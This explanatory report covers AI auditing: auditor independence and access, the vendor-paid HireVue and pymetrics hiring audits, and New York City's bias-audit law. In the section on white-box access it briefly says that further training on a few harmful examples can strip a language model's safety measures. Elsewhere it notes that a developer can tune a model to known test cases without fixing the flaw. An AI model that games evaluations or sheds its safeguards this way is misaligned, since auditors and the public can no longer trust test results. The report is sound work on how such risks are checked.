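# AI auditing firms and the independent assessment of commercial AI systems for harm

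## What an AI audit is, who carries it out, and who can see what

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated claims or standards, or for harms. Employers use AI systems to rank job applicants, banks use them to score borrowers, and hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse. The company that builds or sells an AI system is its vendor, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. Most of these employers, banks and hospitals bought their systems from a vendor. Demand for audits exists largely because deployers, and the people whose applications or scans go through the system, have few ways to check what the vendor tells them.

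The word "audit" has separate histories in accounting and social science. In accounting, an outside firm inspects a company's books at the company's invitation. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces algorithm audits back to decades of social science experiments that measured discrimination in housing and employment. Researchers typically sent landlords or employers applications that differed only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and did not ask their permission first. Much of the present confusion about what counts as an AI audit seems to come from people having only one of these histories in mind.

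Formal definitions of an audit agree on the basics. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent MIT Press book that calls an audit a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the main claims about an AI system, expectations of it or requirements it must meet under a standard. The international guideline ISO 19011, as cited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), adds that the process should be independent and documented, and that the auditor should judge the evidence against set criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses such criteria to distinguish audits from impact assessments, which are usually internal. Under this framework, an effective external audit must reach a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on. The US telecommunications agency NTIA holds in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that an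 audit should at least be able to validate a company's claims about the system's performance, its limits and how the company governs it.

### Testing, benchmarks and investigations

All large vendors test their own products, and they sometimes find harm. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after finding in an internal review that it discriminated against women. The public learned of this from a Reuters report in 2018. Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word than "audit" when a product team tests its own product, since the team has a stake in the result and no duty to publish it.

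Testing is not an audit just because outsiders do it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, describes outside assessors who design tests in specialised fields or add capacity when a developer is busy. Their work mostly extends the developer's own testing, and checking the developer's claims is a smaller part.

A benchmark score, the result of a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is narrower still. It is useful for comparing one model with another. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) lists benchmarks as one component of a model audit, alongside adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and studies of the system's wider effects. It treats governance and security audits as separate work. Scores can also mislead. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024)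 points out that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Even honest tests often fail to measure what the assessor wants to know, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that do so reliably.

A regulator's investigation differs from an audit mainly because the regulator can compel a company to comply. An investigation usually starts from a suspected breach of law and can end in an order or a fine, whereas an audit ends in a report. Diakopoulos writes that audits produce information that somebody else must then understand and use. The line between audits and regulators' work is blurred, though. Guidance from the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces ISO notes that count government agencies among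 third-party auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool before sale as an audit. It adds that the agency has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data, so legal power over a vendor does not guarantee a thorough check.

### First, second and third parties

In quality management, ANSI describes a first-party audit as an organisation's check of itself, a second-party audit as a customer's check of a supplier, and a third-party audit as a check by an independent body with no direct relationship to either, such as a certifier or a regulator. By these definitions, a hospital that tests a vendor's software before relying on it is doing a second-party audit.

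Writers on AI define the labels differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, defines second-party auditors as contractors the company hires and third-party auditors as those with no contractual relationship with it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) follows this usage and classes the "big four" accounting firms as second-party auditors. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, call hired auditors "external" and reserve "third-party" for people who work without the company's knowledge or approval.

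Definitions of a third-party audit differ. In 2018 Facebook commissioned the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues cite this as an example of a third-party audit. Under the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, it would be a second-party audit because Facebook had a contract with the nonprofit.

The ambiguity helps vendors, because many readers will take "third-party" to mean that the vendor did not pay. The broad definition is still more practical. It defines a third-party audit as one by a body that neither built the system nor uses it, whoever pays. Under this definition, readers can learn very little from the label unless they also know who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor could look at. Raji and colleagues reach much the same view and recommend looking at the specific arrangements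 of each audit.

### Independence, access and scope

Independence is the auditor's freedom from people with a stake in the result. Auditors most obviously lose it when they audit their own work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that helped design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Payment is a less obvious threat, because an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to keep findings narrow and positive, as Farley and Lansang note.

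*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* lists possible remedies, including legal liability for false assurance, government selection of the auditor, and bans on auditors selling other services to the same client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms that would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

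Little of this is binding yet. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord that calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. According to Desai, it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but readers can check the accord for these omissions themselves.

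Access means what the auditor may examine. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, and at each higher level an auditor can find harms they would miss at the level below.

An auditor with "black-box" access can only send inputs to the system and study its outputs. Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer whose customers complain about high premiums. Each customer knows only their own price, which isn't enough to show a pattern. An auditor who submits many test applications can show that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes.

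Access to the model's internals ("white-box" access) lets an auditor examine the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and train the model further. This is especially useful for finding abilities that the model has but doesn't normally show. A chatbot may refuse every harmful request that an auditor types and still retain the harmful knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. An auditor who sees only the outputs might or might not find a wording that gets past the refusals, and would have little idea how weak the safety measures were.

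"Outside-the-box" access covers documents, data and staff from the organisation around the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material in them, including child-abuse content that earlier users had overlooked. A model's weights contain no readable list of its training data, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically leaves that data out. In the insurance example, the company's records show that the quotes were high because the system relied on old data, from a time when those districts had many young drivers and more accidents. Some facts are known only to employees. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) therefore gives assessors a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, with interview questions to check whether those people did their part.

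The levels of access are only loosely ordered, since an auditor can receive training documents without access to the weights. How much access an auditor needs is disputed. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, mainly because a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a better case for testing outputs than Google did. Such tests examine the actual system, work on any kind of model, and show how it would behave in practice, so the paper treats input/output access as the necessary minimum.

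Both positions can be right, because the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Output tests can establish that an insurer charges one district more than another, but they are weak evidence for a vendor's claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. Vendors also reasonably worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors interfaces that run their tests without releasing the weights, or secure rooms on the vendor's premises.

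An audit's scope is the set of products, harms and dates it covers. Every audit has to leave things out, and customers can be misled if they read a narrow finding as approval of the whole system. In October 2023, Microsoft's news service ran a Guardian article about a woman's death beside an AI-generated poll that asked readers to guess the cause. An audit that checked the polls only for slurs and obscenities would have passed this one, because the harm came from where it appeared. Microsoft responded by switching off such polls on all news articles.

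An audit's scope is also limited in time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the vendor changes the model or the software around it. They propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models), so that readers can tell how much the auditor took on trust. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits.

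### The auditors and who pays them

The field was small when *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed it. Of 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Three years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) still found the work fragmented and largely ad hoc. Auditors fall into recognisable kinds, which differ most in where their money comes from.

Small consultancies specialise in auditing algorithms. O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) is the best known, and BABL AI audits hiring tools. The company whose system they audit often pays their fee. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, has said that she most often loses an audit job because the client's lawyers warn that the company could no longer plead ignorance if the audit found a problem it couldn't fix. If her experience is typical, companies are probably more likely to have a system audited when they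 expect good results.

Other firms sell governance software that companies use to monitor their own models for errors or drift. Farley and Lansang list two of these firms, Fiddler and Arthur, alongside ORCAA as part of a growing industry of hired auditors. But a customer who chooses what to measure with the software and sees the results first is doing something closer to a first-party audit.

Accounting firms such as Deloitte and security assessors such as Schellman and A-LIGN now also assess AI systems. The company being assessed pays for the work, much as it pays for a financial audit, and some of these firms issue certificates against a published standard. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut on price by careless ones.

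Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Transluce study the most capable models. Grants and donations pay for most of their work, so they don't depend on vendors' fees. They may well still depend on a vendor's goodwill, because the vendor decides who sees an unreleased model. According to a comment from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer" for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. The comment presents Redwood as mostly free of a constraint that other organisations face.

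Academics and journalists usually work uninvited, on university salaries, research grants or a newsroom's budget. ProPublica and The Markup have both audited algorithms this way. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) says that outsiders may have to rely on public data, while insiders can read internal documents but their independence is open to doubt. Companies can also cut off the little access outsiders have. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform, saying that their data collection broke its terms of service.

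Stein and colleagues recommend that government bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, funded by a mix of public budgets and industry fees. They also recommend that private firms do much of the governance and security work under public oversight.

### Who can see what

Even generous access to the vendor gives an auditor only part of what it needs to find harm. For example, a woman asks a bank for a loan to buy a van for her business, and the bank scores her application with an outside vendor's model. The score is low, and a loan officer refuses the loan. The vendor chose the training data and knows how the model turns an application into a score, but it may never learn of the refusal, and it does not know whether the officer followed the score or overrode it. The woman knows that the bank turned her down and whether she then borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or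 gave up the business, but she has probably never heard of the vendor.

| | Design and training data | Inputs and outputs | Decision taken | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vendor** | Yes | Only if the system runs on its servers or the deployer sends records back | Rarely | Rarely |
| **Deployer** | Only what the vendor discloses | Yes | Yes | Partly: repayment by the people it accepted |
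| **Auditor** | If the vendor or the law allows it | Its own test cases; real records if someone supplies them | Only from the deployer or the people affected | Only from the deployer, public records or the people affected |
| **Affected person** | No | Her own application, seldom the score | Her own, often without the full reason | Her own and nobody else's |

The last column is the hardest to fill. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications, accepts 700 and refuses 300. It will eventually learn how many of the 700 repaid, but not how many of the 300 would have, because it did not lend to them. Its records therefore cannot show how many refusals were mistakes or whether the mistakes fell more heavily on one group. An auditor with all the vendor's documents could not determine this either.

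Audits can go much further when outcomes are public. ProPublica examined a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that predicted whether defendants would commit further crimes. It compared the scores with defendants' later criminal records, which it needed to identify wrong predictions, and found that the system falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

What an audit can find therefore depends largely on who hires the auditor. A vendor can give access to the items in the first column of the table and perhaps some in the second, but the deployer controls most of the rest. Diakopoulos notes that an auditor may need access to several organisations at once, because a deployer often builds on a model that another company supplies. Brundage and colleagues focus their proposal on the developers of frontier models, but accept that separate checks are needed in the settings where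 people use those models.

People affected by a system also hold evidence, but each has only their own case. Some auditors pool this evidence by asking many users to donate records of their dealings with the system. Diakopoulos rates such data as more realistic than data from simulated users. The method works best when users know that an algorithm is involved, and people who are refused a loan often do not know this.

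## Hiring software audited at the vendor's invitation

In 2020 two American sellers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, each paid outsiders to check whether their products treated different groups of applicants fairly. Few AI companies had invited such audits before. Both vendors got good results, which became public in early 2021, but their auditors had looked at very different things.

### HireVue and ORCAA

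HireVue's software recorded job applicants answering set questions on a webcam, and could also give them short games meant to measure mental traits. Algorithms could then score both. The company had more than 700 customers by January 2021. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reports the chief executive's estimate that about 20% of them used the automated scoring, while the rest had people watch the videos.

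The audit followed public criticism. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US nonprofit, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. EPIC (2021) says it argued that the tools, which then included analysis of applicants' faces, were "unproven, invasive, and prone to bias". HireVue denied doing anything illegal. By December 2019 it had told Fortune (2019) that it was choosing an independent auditor.

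HireVue chose ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, which carried out the audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of the software, pre-built assessments for early-career applicants, including students. These assessments scored applicants on eight competencies, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue built around an employer's own data, such as sales figures or how long staff stayed.

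The audit consisted mostly of conversations. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff. Outside the company, it spoke to one customer, a researcher on AI fairness, and three organisations representing neuro-atypical or minority candidates. It asked them how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. ORCAA then arranged the answers in a grid of people and concerns, picked out the most pressing concerns with HireVue, and recorded what HireVue planned to do about each.

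ORCAA also read HireVue's documentation but did not examine the code or training data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not limited the auditors' access, and that ORCAA's approach focused on how the algorithm affected people. O'Neil declined to comment.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but it also found some problems. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they seemed to contain too little to score, and analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed across ethnic groups. The main cause was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue responded by having the algorithm score short answers too, which closed the gap in referrals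 to human scorers. ORCAA gives no figures on whether those candidates then did better or worse, and it relied on HireVue's account of which fixes were complete.

HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release on 12 January 2021. ORCAA's sentence had begun "The assessments", meaning the ones it had studied. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name, so the quotation reads as if it covered everything the company sold. The release identified the early-career product but called it "a representative use case", whereas ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In defence, Zuloaga said the product overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took.

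The same release announced that HireVue had dropped facial analysis from new assessments. The company had begun phasing it out before the auditors arrived, so they did not prompt the change. Zuloaga told Kahn that non-verbal data in most cases added only about 0.25% to a model's predictive power.

Critics objected quickly. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's analysis into marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". Readers had to sign a legal agreement to open the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied misrepresenting anything, and Jacob Appel of ORCAA blamed the lack of legal standards for how companies release audit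 results.

The complaint about the press release seems well founded. ORCAA is harder to fault because it stated the limits of its work plainly, although "work as advertised" was a generous phrase from auditors who had not tested the models themselves. HireVue had also commissioned a review of its psychological methods, Landers Workforce Science's *HireVue IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2020). It also relied on staff interviews and documents, which ran to nearly 1,000 pages according to HireVue.

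### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Both vendors measured fairness mainly with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact, in which a seemingly neutral procedure disadvantages a group. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978.

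Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and 100 of the men pass a screening test, a rate of 50%. If 84 women pass, their rate is 42% and the impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, which satisfies the rule. If only 76 women pass, the ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, which does not.

The rule is a rough guide, especially with small groups. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily produce a gap of two people. According to ORCAA, HireVue therefore treated a ratio above 0.8 as reassuring only with at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall, and also ran a test of statistical significance.

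The impact ratio also depends on where the employer sets the pass mark. Two groups can do equally well around the middle of the scores but differ a good deal near the top. This mattered for pymetrics, which sorted applicants into three tiers, with cut-offs typically at the 50th and 70th percentiles. It claimed that every model it released had a ratio of at least 0.8 at both cut-offs.

### The pymetrics audit

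The pymetrics product was a set of twelve computer games. An employer's best-performing staff in a role, usually 50 to 100 people, played the games, and a model learned how their play differed from that of a comparison group. It then recommended applicants who played like the high performers. Before release, pymetrics tested each model on the records of more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their sex and ethnicity. If a model failed the four-fifths rule, the company's data scientists looked for another that passed, and they did not release a model if they found none.

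pymetrics asked researchers at Northeastern University in Boston to check this claim. Under the contract that Northeastern University signed in March 2020, pymetrics paid the university $104,465. It could read any publication 30 days in advance, start fixing problems and have its fixes described in the text, but it could not edit the findings or stop their release. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, agreed not to work for a competitor of pymetrics. That clause protected the company's secrets and did nothing for his independence from pymetrics itself.

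Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, explain that they took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering their findings, so that pymetrics could not make payment depend on a good result. The auditors' final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describes the payments as "up-front". That is a slight overstatement, because the contract, which the auditors published with the budget, set three instalments, the last due up to 30 days after the completion date.

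Auditors had much deeper access at pymetrics than at HireVue. They worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics had loaded with its source code and eight "notebooks", files in which its data scientists build models step by step. One notebook was a blank template, and the other seven came from finished projects for employers. The company had picked five of the seven at random from the previous six months, and a sixth because the employer had asked for extensive changes to the bias testing. The seventh came with all its data. The auditors kept their planned tests secret from the company. At the end, they watched a data scientist build and release a model to confirm that the code they had studied was the code in use.

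The auditors asked five questions. The simplest was whether the code correctly calculated the four-fifths rule for the seven groups that pymetrics tested (two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories), and it did. They also confirmed that the models did not use sex or ethnicity as an input. They then tried to make the system release a biased model by feeding it doctored data about an employer's staff. Every attempt failed because the software either corrected for the bad data or could not produce a model that passed.

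Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading a model anyway. To guard against human error, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which Wilson and colleagues judged reasonable protection.

The last question was about assumptions made in preparing the data. When a player's result was missing, pymetrics filled the gap with the median for all players. The auditors found that some groups had more missing results than others and groups often played differently, so the median could misrepresent some of them. They repeated the bias test with other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still met the four-fifths rule, even when only the top 20% of scores counted as a pass.

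The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the agreed scope. One weakness was that they could not directly check whether the pool of earlier players used in every bias test resembled the people who would apply for a given job. They had to rely partly on an internal pymetrics study. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper. According to a note in it, they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

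### What passing the rule leaves out

The four-fifths rule cannot show that a test picks people who will be good at the job. An employer who drew names from a hat would satisfy it in the long run, since every group would have the same chance. Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, because as computer scientists they did not feel qualified to. ORCAA checked that HireVue's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but the reviewers could themselves be poor judges of who will do well.

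A test can also pass equal shares of two groups and still be less accurate for one of them. It might pick out the strongest men while choosing among the women almost at random. The selection rates would look fine, but able women would lose jobs to less able women.

Testing sex and race separately can also hide disparities between combined groups, such as Black women and white women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women pass. Men pass at 55% and women at 50%, a ratio of 0.91, and the ratio of Black to white applicants is also 0.91. But Black women pass at only two-thirds of the rate of white women or Black men. The Northeastern auditors agreed beforehand not to test combined groups. pymetrics had been interested in exploring them, but saw a legal risk in choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators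 did not recognise.

Auditors often cannot calculate a ratio for disabled applicants, because employers seldom ask about disability on application forms. ORCAA reported that HireVue considered disability "when possible", depending on customers' data. Even with good data, a single ratio would combine applicants who struggle with different parts of the assessment, such as a deaf applicant and one whose hands shake. People ORCAA interviewed worried about candidates with speech disorders, for example. HireVue planned to tell candidates to contact the employer's diversity team before starting, which left any adjustment to the employer. The pymetrics games had settings for colour-blindness and dyslexia, but none of the auditors' five questions concerned these settings.

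Neither audit followed real applicants through to an employer's decision. pymetrics said it retested models on actual applicants and withdrew any that failed, but the auditors excluded this retesting from their scope. The results would probably have been the best available evidence of harm to applicants, rather than just the risk of harm.

### Who pays and who sets the scope

Engler argues against vendor-paid audits in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. He says the prospect of repeat business can sway any one auditor, and the need to sell audits also determines which firms survive. He points out that academics with other means of support did the more thorough of these two audits, while a consultancy that needed the fee did the thinner one. Raji and colleagues see a clear precedent in other industries for audits compromised because the audited company selected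 or paid the auditor.

Two audits are too few to separate the effect of payment from everything else that differed between them. Both vendors paid, but only one got a thin audit. HireVue said the narrow focus was ORCAA's idea, and ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged the company to pick a "challenging" case.

The pymetrics audit is better evidence on scope. The auditors promised in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, and pymetrics had built its software to satisfy that rule, so a pass was likely from the start. Wilson and colleagues themselves say the audit succeeded largely because pymetrics already had documented practices that could be "objectively evaluated". A vendor can honestly get a favourable report by inviting people to check what it does well.

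The main defense of vendor-invited audits is that nobody outside the company would see the code without the vendor's cooperation. Another Brookings article notes that little is known about how screening tools work, partly because vendors treat the algorithms and data as proprietary. Deborah Raji told The Markup that auditors who try to get around this may break computer access laws. The pymetrics findings support this defense, since an outsider could have sent in test applicants for years without learning that a data scientist could skip the bias check or that missing results were unevenly spread across groups.

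Wilson and colleagues also defend taking payment. They argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, only people with other funding could do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing.

The reply is convincing about access, but a vendor can give auditors its code without choosing their questions. Engler recommends that auditors be paid before they report, have no other financial ties to the company, and examine a representative sample of models with direct access to data, code or the models themselves. The right to publish unfavorable findings, which Northeastern secured before it knew its results, matters at least as much. According to The Markup, nondisclosure agreements cover almost all audit reports, so the public probably sees a flattering selection.

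Some specialists would not call either exercise an audit. Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, which offers a certification course for AI auditors. He argued in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that neither qualified because there were no common standards.

### The firms and the rule since 2021

HireVue has continued to hire outside auditors. In January 2023, it announced that DCI Consulting Group would test its algorithms ahead of New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools, this time including combinations of race and gender (HireVue, 2023). HireVue's recorded interviews remained in use, and The Walrus' *Companies Are Outsourcing Job Interviews to AI. What Could Go Wrong?* describes a man who took one in 2024 for a design job at the grocery chain Kroger. ORCAA now lists New York bias audits among its services.

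pymetrics is now part of Harver, another hiring-software company. Its former head, Frida Polli, became Harver's chief data scientist and supported audits at the level of the vendor, telling Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* that a change to her algorithm would affect all her clients.

The four-fifths rule is losing federal support. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC was already planning to rescind its part of the guidelines, and the National Law Review reported a projected effective date of January 2027. Title VII still stands. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) quotes experts who advised employers to keep testing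 for adverse impact.

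## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

HireVue and pymetrics chose to be audited, but New York City's Local Law 144 makes audits compulsory for some hiring software. An employer may not use such software unless an independent auditor has checked within the past year how it treated different groups, normally using records of real applicants. The employer must also post the results online. These duties fall on the employer, even though a vendor usually built the software.

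New York City passed its law on bias audits of hiring tools in late 2021. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, drafted the detailed rules twice and delayed enforcement twice before starting on 5 July 2023.

### Which tools count

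The law applies to any "automated employment decision tool", a term that covers only software that passes two tests. The first, technical test in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the software to produce a prediction or classification, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview. A computer must also have determined, at least in part, which inputs matter and how much. A program that only transcribes a video interview falls outside the law.

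Under the second test, the tool must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP takes this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached on other grounds.

Two employers can buy the same program for scoring CVs and only one of them may need an audit. An employer that gives the score 50% of the weight when choosing whom to interview, work experience 30% and references 20% needs an audit. One that gives the score 30%, experience 40% and references 30% does not, although a poor score could keep an applicant from getting an interview at either company.

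DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law covers tools used for early screening, even if they don't make the final choice. The law does not cover searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to an office there.

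### What the audit must calculate

If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates the share of each demographic group that went forward, then divides it by the highest group's share to get the group's impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but need not do it for age or disability. The Northeastern team had agreed to leave out the combinations in its audit of pymetrics.

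Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the pass mark to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score and calculates what share of each group scored above it. This can miss a disparity among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.25, which the audit does not have to report.

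In one of the worked examples in DCWP's rule, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women go forward, so the women's selection rate is 0.98 times the men's. Every ratio for race is also above four-fifths. Among the groups that combine sex and race, only Native American or Alaska Native women fall below that threshold, with seven of 17 going forward and a ratio of 0.79. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the employer must still publish the group's numbers and selection rate. There is good reason for the exemption, because one person can change a small group's ratio considerably. If one more of the 17 women had gone forward, the ratio would have been 0.90.

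The law sets no pass mark for audited tools. In another of the examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women score above the median at a third of the rate of the highest-scoring groups. Local Law 144 would let an employer publish that result and keep using the tool, though DCWP reminds employers that other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

An auditor could do all of this with a spreadsheet of applicants' results, sex and race, without seeing the code or running the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. A New York audit can therefore be much shallower than the one at pymetrics, but it does use real applicants' results, unlike either invited audit.

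### Who may audit, and what employers must publish

DCWP's rule disqualifies auditors who helped build, distribute or use the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

Firms in this market include specialists in auditing algorithms, such as ORCAA and Eticas; human-resources consultancies, such as DCI Consulting, which HireVue hired; and companies that sell AI governance software, such as Holistic AI. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas built to run the required tests.

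Law firms sell a related service. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which would normally keep any problems confidential.

The employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. For each group, it lists the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios. The summary must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The city has no central register of audits, so anyone comparing employers has to search their websites one at a time.

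Employers must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool's use and what it will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The fines are small for a large company. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, according to the law's text on intro.nyc, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. They also note that the law doesn't make clear whether violations accrue per tool, per applicant or per job posting, and that it gives applicants no right to sue.

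### Pooled data can hide one employer's disparity

Small employers often have too few applicants for a meaningful ratio, so DCWP allows an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool.

The difficulty is that the pooled ratio can look fine while one employer's ratio does not. Suppose that employers A and B use the same tool, and that A has four times as many applicants:

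| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer A** | 160 of 400 (40%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 0.95 |
| **Employer B** | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| **Pooled** | 200 of 500 (40%) | 172 of 500 (34.4%) | 0.86 |

At employer B, women pass at half the rate of men. If the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only a few times in a thousand. But most of the women in the pool applied to A, so the pooled ratio is 0.86, which is above the four-fifths threshold. B can post that figure on its website, and a woman thinking of applying there would have no way to know about the gap.

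The same tool could easily give such different results at two companies, for example, if they were hiring for different jobs. DCWP does not require the employers in a pool to be filling the same type of position. The auditor has both sets of records and could quickly calculate B's ratio, as could B itself, but the rule does not require either of them to publish it.

Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists at no individual employer. Suppose employer C passes half of its applicants of each sex, and employer D passes a tenth. If 400 men and 100 women apply to C, and 100 men and 400 women apply to D, then 210 of 500 men pass overall, but only 90 of 500 women. The pooled ratio is 0.43, although each employer passed men and women at the same rate. Publishing the pooled ratio alongside a separate ratio for each employer with enough applicants would deal with both problems.

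### The search for published audits

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' bias audits as a job applicant might. Wright and colleagues had randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

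The researchers checked everything the students had flagged and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

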